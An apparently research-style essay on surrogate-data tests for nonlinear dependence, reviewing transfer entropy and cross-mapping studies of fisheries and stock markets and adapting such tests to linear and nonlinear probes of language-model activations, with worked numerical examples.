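The last step is meant to separate coupling from correlation. With more data, the nearest neighbours are closer, so the estimates should improve if the variables are coupled. Sugihara and colleagues simulated two fish populations that responded to the same environment but did not affect each other. The populations were correlated, but the cross-map skill did not converge. They also applied the method to Californian catches of sardine and anchovy from 1928 to 2006. Neither species' record helped to estimate the other's, but both contained information about sea temperature. This suggests that temperature, rather than competition, explained why one species was abundant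 when the other was scarce.

Nearest-neighbour averages can follow a straight line as well as a curve. If two series are correlated Gaussian noise, days with similar values of one tend to have similar values of the other, so the cross-mapping skill is positive. Like transfer entropy, cross-mapping needs a comparison with surrogates before anyone can attribute its result to nonlinear dependence.

### Objections to the causal interpretation

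Researchers often describe transfer entropy as a flow of information from one series to another. *Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2015) gives two examples where this description is misleading. In one, $X$ is a series of coin flips, and $Y_t$ is 1 if $X_{t-1}$ and $Y_{t-1}$ differ and 0 if they are equal. The transfer entropy from $X$ to $Y$ is 1 bit. But the past of $X$ alone gives no information about $Y_t$, and neither does the past of $Y$ alone. The bit is available only from both together, so it makes little sense to say it came from $X$.

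In their other example, $X$ and $Y$ are both coin flips, and a third series $Z$ records whether their previous values differed. The transfer entropy from either $X$ or $Y$ to $Z$ is zero, although $X$ and $Y$ together determine $Z$. The transfer entropy from $X$ to $Z$ rises to 1 bit if the calculation also conditions on the past of $Y$. The two-bit activation described earlier has the same structure. A measure applied to one source at a time will miss this kind of dependence even if it is fully sensitive to nonlinearity.

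James and colleagues accept that transfer entropy measures how much one series reduces uncertainty about another, and object only to interpreting it as a flow. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) had already described transfer entropy as a conditional correlation rather than a direct effect. Third variables can also create spurious links. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) reports many such links in branching networks when transfer entropy is used without appropriate conditioning.

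Sugihara and colleagues acknowledge a different weakness in cross-mapping. If $X$ drives $Y$ so strongly that $Y$ just follows it, the estimates converge in both directions, and the method wrongly indicates mutual influence. A later extension can resolve the ambiguity by testing for a delay between cause and effect, provided the delay is long enough to detect. Noise and short records also limit how far the skill can rise. Sugihara and colleagues report that the method still worked on most of about 72 fish species with noisy records of only 35–40 points, but they say it remains to be seen how widely it applies.

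Ma and colleagues explicitly leave aside whether their measures capture causes, so their results are best read as claims about dependence, which is also what matters for probes.

### Two studies of stock markets

In an earlier study from the same group, *Linear and nonlinear market correlations*, Haluszczynski, Laut and colleagues (2017) analysed the daily returns of 152 companies that remained in the S&P 500 from 1985 to 2015. They divided the record into overlapping windows of 1,000 trading days (about four years), each starting 20 days after the previous one. In each window, they estimated the mutual information between every pair of stocks, using 16 bins per stock, and compared it with the average over 20 Fourier surrogates that kept the correlations between stocks.

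Until the 2008 financial crisis, average dependence followed a similar path in the data and the surrogates. From November 2008, mutual information was higher in the data than in the surrogates, and the gap widened until mid-2012, during the European debt crisis. This surprised Haluszczynski and colleagues, who had expected dependence to become more linear in a crisis because stocks tend to fall together.

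Correlation nevertheless tracked most of the changes in mutual information. Haluszczynski and colleagues converted both measures into distances between stocks, with smaller distances for stronger dependence, and averaged them in each window. Across windows, the average correlation distance had a correlation of 0.958 with the average mutual-information distance, and of 0.992 when they calculated mutual information from the surrogates. Correlation therefore accounted for about 92% of the variation in the original mutual-information distance and 98% of the variation in the surrogate one (the squares of these figures).

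Ma and colleagues used 12,785 daily prices per stock, from January 1973 to April 2022, for 11 stocks from the German DAX index and 17 from the US Dow Jones. They calculated transfer entropy and cross-map skill in 594 windows, again 1,000 days long and 20 days apart, and averaged each measure over 50 surrogates. To compare two measures, they correlated their values across windows and squared the result. For both indices, correlation explained around 90% of the variation in cross-map skill on the surrogates for most of the period. It explained less of the variation on the original data, particularly after the dot-com crash of 2002 and at the start of the 2008 crisis. They inferred that correlation is a good proxy for linear causality but misses a nonlinear part.

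Two formulas printed in the paper by Ma and colleagues need correcting before the study can be reproduced. In the population model, one term of the second rule has $x(t)$ where it should have $y(t)$, apparently by mistake. The formula for surrogates replaces the original phases with random ones. If the same random phases were used for two stocks, this would set every phase difference to zero and make the surrogates more strongly correlated than the data. The text describes the correct procedure, which adds the random phases to the original ones.

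Ma and colleagues' test for convergence is a more serious concern. It requires the standard deviation of the skill to shrink below a threshold, which can happen when the skill settles at a constant level, whereas Sugihara and colleagues require the skill to improve as the record grows. Ordinary correlation between two stocks could therefore pass the test, which may help explain why surrogate cross-mapping resembles correlation so closely.

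### How noise can look like nonlinearity

Ma and colleagues define the nonlinear share of a measure $\psi$ as

$$\psi_{nl} = 1 - R^2, \qquad R = \mathrm{corr}(\psi, \tilde\psi),$$

where $\tilde\psi$ is the average of the same measure over the surrogates and the correlation is across windows. Anything that makes $\psi$ vary differently from $\tilde\psi$ counts as nonlinear, including estimation error. Averaging over 50 surrogates removes most of the error from $\tilde\psi$, but each window supplies only one estimate of $\psi$.

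Suppose two stocks have a purely linear relation whose strength changes over time. The measured value in each window is the linear part plus an estimation error with a standard deviation of 0.02 bits. Then $R^2$ is the variance of the linear part divided by the total variance. The first two rows of the table show the resulting "nonlinear share" for a period when the linear part varies a lot and for one when it varies little.

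| Standard deviation of linear part | Added to the linear part | $R^2$ | "Nonlinear share" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | error, standard deviation 0.02 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 0.01 | error, standard deviation 0.02 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 0.04 | constant nonlinear part of 0.10 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 0.04 | nonlinear part twice the linear part | 1.00 | 0% |

With no nonlinear dependence, the share is 20% in one period and 80% in the other. It rises when the market is steady because the same error then makes up more of the variation. The last two rows show the opposite failure, where the formula gives zero however large the nonlinear part is, because a nonlinear part that is constant or moves in proportion to the linear part does not reduce $R^2$.

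An error of 0.02 bits is realistic for transfer entropy. With eight bins per variable, a window of 1,000 days is spread over 512 combinations of today's value, yesterday's value and the other stock's value yesterday. Extending the earlier approximation for the bias of mutual information to this case gives a transfer entropy of about 0.28 bits for unrelated series, with a standard deviation of about 0.02 bits. If one stock's return had a correlation of 0.1 with another's return on the previous day, the true transfer entropy would be only about 0.007 bits. The surrogates have a similar bias, but the random error remains. Barnett and colleagues also warn that estimates based on bins often fail to converge to the correct value.

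The same problem affects the comparison with correlation. Because the surrogate measure is an average of 50 estimates and the original is a single estimate, correlation should explain more of the surrogate measure than of the original even if all dependence is linear. In the first row of the table, a perfect proxy for linear dependence would explain nearly 100% of the surrogate measure but only 80% of the original.

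A simple check would be to treat one surrogate as the data and calculate its "nonlinear share" against the average of the others. This would show how large the share is when nonlinearity is absent by construction. Only a share above that level would be evidence of nonlinear dependence.

The number of windows overstates how much data supports these figures, because neighbouring windows share 980 of their 1,000 days and the whole record contains only 12 windows that do not overlap. Ma and colleagues also plot how the nonlinear share changes over time, which requires calculating $R^2$ from a shorter run of windows that may contain very little independent information.

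$R^2$ describes how well one measure follows the ups and downs of another, whatever their levels, so even a correctly measured $R^2$ would not show that correlation underestimates dependence. Showing that requires finding more dependence in the data than in the surrogates, as Haluszczynski and colleagues did for mutual information after 2008.

Ma and colleagues also offer practical evidence, since trading strategies based on their measures often outperformed those based on correlation. In their example with the chemical companies Bayer and BASF, a strategy using *surrogate* cross-mapping earned about six times as much as one using correlation. Surrogates contain no nonlinear dependence by design, so this advantage cannot have come from nonlinear information.

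### Negative nonlinearity

Haluszczynski and colleagues measured the nonlinear share differently, by comparing levels within each window:

$$\zeta = \frac{|I - \langle I^*\rangle|}{I},$$

where $I$ is the mutual information of the data and $\langle I^*\rangle$ its average over the surrogates. They took the absolute value because the surrogates sometimes had *more* mutual information than the data, and they admit that the meaning of such "negative nonlinearities" is not entirely clear.

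Estimation error is one explanation. If dependence is purely linear, $I - \langle I^*\rangle$ should scatter around zero and be negative about half the time. Taking the absolute value makes the average share positive. With an error of 0.02 bits and a mutual information of 0.25 bits, $\zeta$ would average about 6% even without nonlinear dependence.

A negative difference can also be real. If two stocks stay flat for 1,000 days except for one day when both crash by the same amount, their correlation is 1. Their mutual information is only about 0.011 bits, because each stock's return is almost always zero and there is little uncertainty about it to remove. As with the single large shock described earlier, randomising the phases spreads the crash over the whole window. The surrogates are then two identical series of noise, so destroying the nonlinear structure has raised the mutual information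 to 4 bits if we sort the values into 16 equally filled bins.

Real stocks also move on ordinary days, so the effect would be milder, but it may explain why Ma and colleagues found, in the later study, that surrogate cross-mapping jumped more sharply than the original measure around events such as the crash of October 1987. They suggest that the linear part of the market's dynamics changed more, perhaps because investors all adjusted their positions at once. A few extreme days would produce the same jump if they raised the correlation for an entire window.

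### How much remains after rescaling

The crash example works because the returns are far from Gaussian. Hartman and Hlinka (2018), in *Nonlinearity in stock networks*, removed this source of disagreement before looking for nonlinearity. A nonlinear rescaling that keeps one stock's returns in the same order does not change its mutual information with another stock, but it can change the correlation considerably, because a few extreme days may dominate the covariance. Hartman and Hlinka therefore rescaled every stock's returns to a Gaussian distribution. From the mutual information $I$ they then subtracted $I_G$, the mutual information of a jointly Gaussian pair with the same correlation, which left the nonlinear part, $I_E = I - I_G$. When each variable is Gaussian on its own, the true value of $I_E$ cannot be negative, so any negative result must come from estimation error.

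Hartman and Hlinka applied this to 89 large companies on the New York Stock Exchange, using 2,608 daily returns from November 2003 to November 2013. In the raw data, many pairs had mutual information far from the Gaussian value. After rescaling, mutual information followed correlation much more closely. The clearest exceptions involved the insurer AIG, whose share price collapsed in 2008. They attribute these exceptions to nonstationarity, since a window that combines calm and crisis periods can show dependence that neither period has by itself.

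To see whether the remaining differences mattered, they connected the stocks with the strongest mutual information into a network and compared its properties with those of networks from 999 Fourier surrogates. With AIG removed, the only tested property that differed significantly was the tendency of well-connected stocks to link to each other. That difference disappeared when they also removed Citigroup and JPMorgan. Data from before the crisis showed no substantial deviation, and the results for London's FTSE 100 and the S&P 500 were similar. Without rescaling, several properties had differed from those of the surrogate networks.

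Haluszczynski and colleagues had seen much the same thing in their own data, where the strongest nonlinear effects appeared in May 2009 and involved the insurer Lincoln National and Citigroup. The two groups disagree mainly about what to call it. If volatility rises for all stocks at once, a large move in one makes a large move in another more likely, even if the directions are unrelated. An investor who ignores this will underestimate risk, but a surrogate test cannot distinguish this shared change in conditions from a nonlinear coupling between two companies.

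The groups also differ on rescaling. Haluszczynski and colleagues did not rescale the returns for their main results, but they report that rescaling would have changed little. They measured average mutual information, whereas Hartman and Hlinka tested the shape of a network, which may not change even if many pairs each have a little nonlinear dependence. Hartman and Hlinka did not report a test for every pair, and they acknowledge that some nonlinearity remains. In a simulation with 0.625 bits of nonlinear information, their method gave an average estimate of 0.687 bits, with a standard deviation of 0.072. The method can evidently detect strong nonlinearity, but an error of that size could hide a weak effect in a single pair.

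The evidence from stocks supports a narrower claim than Ma and colleagues make. Correlation of raw returns can mismeasure dependence, especially when a window contains a crisis, but an ordinary correlation of rescaled returns recovers most of what the raw correlation missed. Hartman and Hlinka describe similar results from earlier work by Hlinka and others on brain scans and climate records. Suitably processed brain scans were close to Gaussian, and networks based on linear correlation were not biased. In the climate data, preprocessing removed most of the apparent nonlinearity, and the researchers could easily locate the rest.

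## What a surrogate for activations would have to preserve

Fourier surrogates suit stock returns because the returns have a fixed order in time. Most probing datasets contain one activation for each of several thousand separate prompts, which the researcher could list in any order. Some activations, such as those at successive tokens of a text, do have a natural order, but they violate other assumptions of the method. A surrogate test for probes therefore needs another way to preserve linear structure. Several methods are reasonable, but they can give opposite answers on the same data.

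### Prompts have no natural order

The Fourier spectrum of a set of labels depends on the order of the prompts, so it reflects how the researcher sorted the file and nothing about the network. This follows directly from the Fourier algorithm, though nobody appears to have published the argument. For example, a dataset might have four prompts with singular nouns (label +1) and four with plural nouns (label −1). If the researcher lists the singular prompts first, about 85% of the labels' power is at the lowest frequency. If the same prompts alternate between singular and plural, all the power is at the highest frequency.

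Adding the same random angles to the phases of every activation coordinate and of the label still preserves the covariances between them, whatever order the examples are in. If the order is random, the correlations at nonzero lags are only noise, and the surrogate pairs behave approximately like draws from a Gaussian distribution with the means and covariances of the data. The researcher could draw from that distribution directly, without a Fourier transform.

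Phase randomisation turns the label into a Gaussian variable too, so a noun might be labelled 0.3 on a scale where singular is +1 and plural is −1. A probe needs classes, so it makes more sense to keep every label as it is and replace only the activations. We then have to decide which properties of each class the replacements should share with the real activations.

### Tokens and layers do have an order

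*Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) distinguishes two ordered series of activations in a language model. A "horizontal" trajectory follows the newest token's activation at a fixed layer as the model generates text, and a "vertical" trajectory follows one token's activation through the layers. The paper reports several signs of chaos, including nearby trajectories that diverge and a fractal structure that is clearest in the last layers.

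The methods they list do not include a surrogate test, which matters for the claim of fractal structure because linear random processes can also produce misleading dimension estimates. Their evidence of divergence is stronger because they slightly changed the input embeddings and ran the model again, which is impossible with recorded data from a star or a stock price.

The standard null hypothesis for a Fourier test along the horizontal trajectory is a linear process with constant weights. We know from the architecture that this is false for a transformer, which *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (Bai, 2025) describes as a nonlinear autoregression whose weights vary over time. Rejecting the hypothesis would therefore give us no information about how the activations encode a particular concept.

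The activations are also non-stationary. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) found that in two language models reading ordinary text, the intrinsic dimension of the activations, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary, rises steadily with token position. The correlation between activations a given number of tokens apart also depends on their position in the text. The previous 500 tokens could explain up to 80% of an activation's variance. A Fourier surrogate has the same statistics at every position, so a test could reject the null hypothesis just because activations late in a text differ from early ones.

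Lubana and colleagues compared the real activations with a stationary surrogate, whose intrinsic dimension stayed nearly constant. This is the closest published use of surrogates on activations, but they made the surrogate by shuffling tokens and averaging autocorrelations, without randomising phases, and used it to reveal non-stationarity. Elsewhere in the study, they applied a Fourier transform along the tokens to separate the slowly changing part of the activations from the fast-changing part.

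Short texts are also a problem because their surrogates have few free angles. A Fourier surrogate of a 20-token sentence has only nine, one for each frequency between zero and the highest. Every coordinate receives the same nine angles, so each surrogate activation is a weighted sum of the sentence's own 20 activations. With so few terms, the surrogate may still closely resemble the original rather than Gaussian noise.

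The vertical trajectory is even less suitable. Each layer has its own weights, so the rule changes at every step, and a model has at most a few hundred layers. The activations at one layer, taken over all the tokens so far, also determine those at the next, without the random shock that the linear Gaussian model assumes.

Researchers who study networks have a large advantage over physicists with a single recording, because they can run thousands of prompts and record the activation at the same layer and token position each time. The means and covariances across prompts are then well defined, even if they differ between layers and positions. Researchers can also record the whole activation, so they have less need for the delay vectors that cross-mapping uses to reconstruct a hidden state. *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models* (2025) built such vectors from a model's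 next-token probabilities at several successive steps, and this made a negligible difference to the estimated dimension.

### Transfer entropy in training and conversation

Transfer entropy also needs an ordered series, and two recent studies found one outside the activations. Pomarico, Cilli and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification*, used the sequence of training sweeps. Their classifiers were tensor networks, which are borrowed from quantum physics and store their parameters as a chain of small arrays. They trained one to recognise dresses, sneakers and bags in 6×6-pixel images, and another to recognise crops in satellite data. Each class had its own part of the network, called a mask, and after every sweep they recorded one number per input feature for each mask.

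Pomarico and colleagues found higher transfer entropy from the sneaker mask to the dress mask on the clothing images than on the satellite data. The difference was about 1.5 standard deviations at delays of two and three sweeps, and 2.8 at a delay of two when they used only the most informative features. They interpret the difference as a causal influence of one mask on the other.

The evidence for that is weak. The z-scores compare the two tasks with each other rather than with surrogates, so they don't show that the transfer entropy exceeds what a linear relation, or even unrelated learning curves, would produce. The sneaker mask developed its structure a few sweeps before the dress mask. If two masks go through the same kind of transition at different times, the earlier one can help predict the later one without affecting it. Training is also a one-off change from random parameters to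 a fitted model, so the series are far from stationary.

*Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (Goodall, Luppi and Mediano, 2026) measures transfer entropy between people in a conversation. It uses a language model to estimate the probability of each speaker's next message, then estimates that probability again with the model's attention blocked from that message to the other speaker's recent messages. The average difference in log-probability is the transfer entropy in bits per token.

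In 300 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity, transfer entropy averaged 1.70 bits per token from persuader to persuadee and 0.05 in the other direction. In counselling sessions, transfer entropy from therapist to client was 1.62 in low-quality sessions and 0.76 in high-quality ones, which fits the view that good counsellors of this type follow the client's lead.

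Goodall and colleagues used surrogates, made by shuffling the messages, only to choose how many earlier messages to include. They warn that a causal interpretation requires stationarity, which real conversations may lack. Their study uses a language model to measure conversations, so the results describe the conversations and not the model's activations. They considered treating conversations as paths through a model's embedding space, but such paths do not readily provide the probability distributions that the formula needs.

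In a check closer to the probing problem, they trained small transformers to compute logic gates and measured how much information about the output was available only from both inputs together. For exclusive-or, it was more than 0.8 bits out of a possible 1. The earlier two-bit example has the same structure, so such estimates can detect what a linear probe misses when the relevant variables are few and known.

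Neither study randomised phases, and repeated literature searches found no published test that does so on a network's hidden states. The searches mostly returned studies of brain recordings and papers on method, such as *A new surrogate data method for nonstationary time series* (2010). Among the brain studies, *Using Information Geometry to Characterize Higher-Order Interactions in EEG* (2025) applied IAAFT separately to each stage of a trial, which kept the changes in power spectrum between stages. A test on long texts could do the same with successive passages. *Spatially Masked Regression Reveals Local and Distributed Predictability in Electrophysiological Recordings* (2026) made surrogates one electrode at a time, which also disrupts the relations between electrodes. To avoid this, surrogates of activations would need the same random angles for every coordinate.

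### Four surrogates that need no order

*Deciphering Dynamical Nonlinearities in Short Time Series Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) points out that each surrogate algorithm addresses a particular null hypothesis. This is also true for data that are not time series. Researchers already use shuffled labels and moment-matched data. The Gaussian and shuffled-residual surrogates described below adapt standard statistical ideas and are not published tests for probes. The calculations comparing all four are also new.

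We can write each activation as $h = \mu_z + r$, where $\mu_z$ is the mean of its class and $r$ is the residual.

The simplest surrogate keeps the activations and shuffles the labels. This preserves every relation among the coordinates and the number of examples in each class, but removes all dependence between activations and labels. If a probe does better on the real labels than on shuffled ones, the activations contain some information about the concept. This is the independence test we already ruled out for our purpose, because that information may be entirely linear.

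To preserve the linear dependence, we can draw the activations of each class from a Gaussian distribution with the real class mean $\mu_z$ and a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the average covariance within the classes. The surrogates then have the same covariance between activation and label as the data, and the same overall covariance among the coordinates.

A nonlinear probe has no advantage on such surrogates. The logarithm of a Gaussian density contains the quadratic term $-\tfrac12 h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h$, which is the same for both classes and cancels when we compare them. For two classes, this leaves

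$$\ln\frac{P(z=1\mid h)}{P(z=0\mid h)} = (\mu_1-\mu_0)^\top \Sigma^{-1} h + \text{constant},$$

which is a weighted sum of the coordinates. A logistic probe can reproduce it exactly. If a nonlinear probe beats a linear one on the real data by more than it does on the surrogates, the classes are not Gaussian with a shared covariance. The residuals may depend on the class, or they may just have a non-Gaussian shape.

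Researchers can make surrogates without assuming a shape for the distribution of residuals by shuffling the real ones. They subtract the class mean from each activation, shuffle the resulting residuals across all the examples, and add each one to the class mean of its new label. The surrogates keep the class means and the pooled distribution of residuals, including any clusters or extreme values, and lose only the relation between residual and class.

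The null hypothesis here is that the concept only shifts the mean. This is one way to state the linear representation hypothesis, because it means that the concept adds the same vector to an activation whatever else the activation contains. A rejection shows that the spread, shape or internal correlations of the activations also depend on the class. The cause may be the dataset rather than the network's encoding. For example, if sentences with plural nouns varied more in length, their activations might be more spread out for that reason.

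**Maximum-entropy surrogates.** Neuroscientists have faced a similar problem with recordings of many neurons. In *Structure in neural population recordings* (2017), Elsayed and Cunningham asked whether patterns across a population of neurons could be an expected by-product of simpler features. Their surrogates keep the data's means and its covariances across times, neurons and experimental conditions, but are otherwise as random as possible, meaning that they come from the highest-entropy distribution with those properties.

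For a language model, token positions could replace times, activation coordinates could replace neurons, and prompts could replace conditions. Such surrogates could keep a separate covariance for every pair of positions, so they would not need the stationarity that Fourier surrogates assume. But they would test for structure in the activations as a whole, and would have to be adapted to test for a particular concept.

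Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, applied the maximum-entropy principle to each class of images in standard datasets. They measured the mean and covariance of each class and generated artificial images with those values. With no other constraint, the maximum-entropy distribution is again a Gaussian, but each class has its own covariance. The artificial handwritten digits are easy to recognise, but the artificial photographs of cats and trucks look like coloured noise.

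Early in training, image classifiers did well on these artificial images, but their accuracy later fell, often ending below chance. In another experiment, Belrose and colleagues edited real photographs so that their mean and covariance matched those of a different class. After about 1,000 training steps, one type of network assigned more than 40% of the edited images to the new class, compared with 10% for random guessing.

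Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) had reported the same order of learning in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, with means and covariances learned first and more complex statistics later. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) describes a simple case in which statistics beyond the covariance begin to help at third order (averages of products of three variables).

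All of this concerns a network's inputs. A trained classifier evidently uses patterns in images that means and covariances don't capture, but it may convert those patterns into a simple difference between class means in a later layer. The experiments therefore don't show that activations encode concepts nonlinearly. A probing test would have to apply moment-matching to the activations themselves.

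Even then, moment-matched surrogates would test for something different from the other three, because a rejection would require structure beyond the class covariances. In the two-bit example, the covariance between $a$ and $b$ is +1 in the "equal" class and −1 in the "unequal" one. Surrogates that keep a separate covariance for each class preserve this difference, so a nonlinear probe still classifies them perfectly. The test would therefore find nothing unusual, even though a linear probe misses all the information.

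### When the surrogates disagree

Suppose an activation has a single coordinate. The class means are −1 and +1, and in both classes the residual is −3 or +3 with equal probability. One class then occupies the points −4 and 2, and the other occupies −2 and 4:

| Activation | −4 | −2 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | − | + | − | + |

The classes share no points, so a nonlinear probe can classify every point correctly. But the classes alternate along the line, so the best single threshold gets three of the four points right, or 75%.

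Shuffling the residuals doesn't change the data distribution here, because the residuals have the same distribution in both classes. The surrogates occupy the same four points with the same probabilities and labels, so a nonlinear probe reaches 100% on them too. The test correctly shows that the concept only shifts the mean.

The Gaussian surrogates have means of −1 and +1 and a standard deviation of 3. The best probe, linear or not, puts the threshold at zero, which is one third of a standard deviation from each mean. Its accuracy is $\Phi(1/3) \approx 63\%$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian. A probe can reach 100% on the real data, so the test rejects the null hypothesis.

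The next table compares the best accuracy any probe could reach on each kind of surrogate with unlimited data, for this example and the two-bit one.

| Data | What the surrogate keeps | Two-bit example | ±3 example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | | 100% | 100% |
| Shuffled labels | Activations and class sizes | 50% | 50% |
| Gaussian classes | Class means, shared covariance | 50% | 63% |
| Shuffled residuals | Class means, pooled residuals | 50% | 100% |
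| Moment-matched | Class means, separate covariances | 100% | 63% |

Both results in the ±3 example are correct. The encoding is linear in the sense that the concept adds a fixed amount to the activation, but the readout is nonlinear because another feature with a larger effect shares the coordinate and a weighted sum cannot remove it. "The concept only shifts the mean" and "a linear probe can read everything about the concept" are equivalent for Gaussian data with a shared covariance, but for other data one can be true without the other.

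Whether a linear probe works also depends on the rest of the activation. Suppose we add a second coordinate that equals +1 when the residual is +3 and −1 when it is −3. A linear probe can then recover the class label exactly by subtracting three times the second coordinate from the first, even though the concept's own contribution has not changed.

The mismatch can also occur in the opposite direction. Suppose one class always has the value −1 and the other is 1 or 5 with equal probability. A threshold at zero classifies every point correctly. But the residuals are 0 in one class and ±2 in the other, so shuffling them across the classes makes the classes overlap at the value 1, and the best accuracy on the surrogates falls to 87.5%. A test based on the accuracy of a nonlinear probe would reject the null hypothesis, even though a linear probe is already perfectly accurate.

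A better statistic for our question is the gap between a nonlinear and a linear probe. In the last example this gap is zero on both the data and the surrogates, so the test would no longer reject. In the ±3 example it is 25 percentage points on the data, 25 on the shuffled-residual surrogates and zero on the Gaussian ones. The Gaussian surrogates are the more relevant comparison for testing whether linear probes miss information, because they show what gap to expect when the best possible probe is linear. With limited data that gap is often not zero, because a nonlinear probe can overfit more. The shuffled-residual surrogates are a useful follow-up, because they can show whether a real gap comes from the shape of the residuals alone.

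### Checking the linear part

As with Fourier surrogates, researchers should check that the data and the surrogates agree on a linear statistic. Accuracy is a poor choice for this. In the ±3 example, the best threshold gets 75% accuracy on the real data and 63% on the Gaussian surrogates, which looks like a failure to preserve linear structure. Training a logistic probe does not produce that threshold. It places the threshold at zero because the example is symmetric about zero, so the probe classifies only the points at −4 and 4 correctly and gets 50% accuracy.

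Squared error works better, because the error of the best linear prediction depends only on means and covariances. In this example, the covariance between activation and label is 1, the activation's variance is 10 and the label's variance is 1. The best linear prediction therefore explains $1^2/(10\times 1) = 10\%$ of the label's variance in both the real data and the surrogates.

Measured by cross-entropy, a logistic probe recovers nearly the same amount of information about the label from the data (about 0.074 bits) as from the Gaussian surrogates (0.076 bits). The real activation contains a full bit about the label, so the probe misses more than 90% of it. If only its accuracy were reported, the probe would appear to have found nothing.

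### Too many dimensions for the data

The worked examples assume that we know the means and covariances. In practice a researcher has to estimate them, and an activation with 4,096 coordinates has

$$\frac{4096 \times 4097}{2} \approx 8.4 \text{ million}$$

distinct variances and covariances. With 1,000 examples in two classes, the estimated covariance matrix is zero along at least 3,098 directions, since the residuals span no more than 998. The formula for the best linear probe requires inverting $\Sigma$, which is impossible for such a matrix.

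Belrose and colleagues had this problem with images of 64×64 pixels. Each image has 12,288 colour values, so the full covariance matrix of a class contains about 150 million entries. They assembled a new dataset with 20,000 images per class and still used shrinkage, a method that moves the noisy estimate towards a simpler matrix. At the same ratio of examples to dimensions, activations with 4,096 coordinates would require about 6,700 examples per class, which is more than many probing datasets have. With shrinkage, the surrogates also no longer have exactly the covariance of the sample, so the check on squared error matters more.

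Noise in the estimated class means can do even more damage. Suppose an activation has 4,096 independent coordinates with variance 1 and contains no information about the concept, and the researcher has 500 examples of each class. In each coordinate, the difference between the two estimated means has variance $1/500 + 1/500 = 0.004$. Summed over all coordinates, the expected squared distance between the means is about 16.4, so they are about four standard deviations apart.

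If the researcher generates surrogates from these estimates as though they were exact, a linear probe trained on enough surrogates can reach $\Phi(2.02) \approx 98\%$ accuracy on them. On fresh real data, no probe could do better than 50%. The surrogates would therefore contain a strong linear signal for a concept that the activations do not encode. Even with estimates from 25,000 real examples per class, the probe could still reach about 61% on surrogates.

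One solution is to split the data into training and test sets before making the surrogates, and to estimate the class means separately in each. The chance differences in the two sets are then unrelated, as they are in real data, so a probe that learns them does no better on the test set. Shuffled residuals need the same precaution because they also use estimated class means. Reducing the number of coordinates first would also help, but the usual method keeps the directions with the most variance, and the concept may lie in a direction with little. Separately, a large number of dimensions reduces the power of the test.

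### Heavy tails and very large coordinates

Transformer activations also tend to have heavy tails, with extreme values much more common than in a Gaussian distribution, and a few coordinates can be far larger than the rest. Gaussian surrogates reproduce neither feature.

A coordinate might be −0.5 for one class and +0.5 for the other, except that the network adds 100 to it on 1% of inputs, regardless of class. A threshold at zero classifies 99.5% of the inputs correctly. The rare large values give the coordinate a standard deviation of about 10, and a Gaussian surrogate spreads that variation over every input, so the best accuracy on the surrogates is only 52%. A single crash that dominated a window had the same effect on the stock surrogates. Shuffling the residuals avoids this problem because the large values stay rare.

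Heavy tails can also create a gap between linear and nonlinear probes when the concept only shifts the mean. Suppose two classes have means of −1 and +1, with heavy-tailed residuals that follow Student's $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom. An activation of 2 favours the second class by odds of 9 to 1, but an activation of 10 favours it by only about 2 to 1, because a value so far from both means is almost as likely in either class. A logistic probe's predicted odds keep rising with the activation, so a nonlinear probe can achieve a lower cross-entropy. Both probes still put the threshold at zero and have the same accuracy. A test that compares cross-entropy against Gaussian surrogates could therefore reject even though the linear probe already makes the best possible decision for every input.

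In the stock data, rescaling each series to a Gaussian distribution removed most effects of this kind. Belrose and colleagues used a similar operation on images, adjusting each pixel value separately so that its distribution matched that of another class. Rescaling is riskier for activations because, although it leaves mutual information unchanged, as with stocks, it changes the weighted sums that a linear probe can compute. A linear probe on rescaled coordinates is a nonlinear probe on the original ones, and the network's own linear maps act on the originals. If the gap disappeared after rescaling, we would know that the nonlinearity was simple and applied to one coordinate at a time, but the linear probe on the original activations would still have missed the information.

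## What independence tests can detect in many dimensions

The examples so far used the accuracy of a nonlinear probe as the surrogate test's statistic, so the result depends on which probe the researcher picks. A quadratic probe, for example, can miss a dependence that a neural network would find. Some measures of dependence avoid this choice because they equal zero only when two variables are independent. These measures work well in a few dimensions, but with thousands of coordinates and a typical number of examples, they detect little beyond linear dependence.

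### Distance covariance and HSIC

If an activation and a label are related, examples with similar activations should tend to have similar labels. Distance covariance, which Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov proposed in 2007, turns this idea into a number. Take three independent examples $(X,Y)$, $(X',Y')$ and $(X'',Y'')$. Let $s=|X-X'|$ and $t=|Y-Y'|$ be the distances between the first two examples, and let $t'=|Y-Y''|$ be the distance in $Y$ between the first and the third. The squared distance covariance is

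$$\mathrm{dCov}^2(X,Y) = E[st] + E[s]\,E[t] - 2E[st'].$$

The first term is large when pairs that are far apart in $X$ are also far apart in $Y$, and the other two together subtract the value expected if the variables were unrelated. The result is zero exactly when $X$ and $Y$ are independent. *Sequential and Simultaneous Distance-based Dimension Reduction* (2019) quotes the theorem behind the test, which applies when the number of dimensions is fixed. As the sample grows, the rescaled sample statistic converges to a limiting distribution if the variables are independent and grows without limit if they are dependent in any way.

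The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) replaces each distance with a kernel, a similarity score such as $e^{-|x-x'|^2/2\gamma^2}$ that falls from 1 towards 0 as two points move apart. Researchers usually set the bandwidth $\gamma$ to the median distance in the sample. *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (Chakraborty and Zhang, 2019) cites a proof that HSIC and a generalised distance covariance are equivalent. Researchers can use either in a permutation test.

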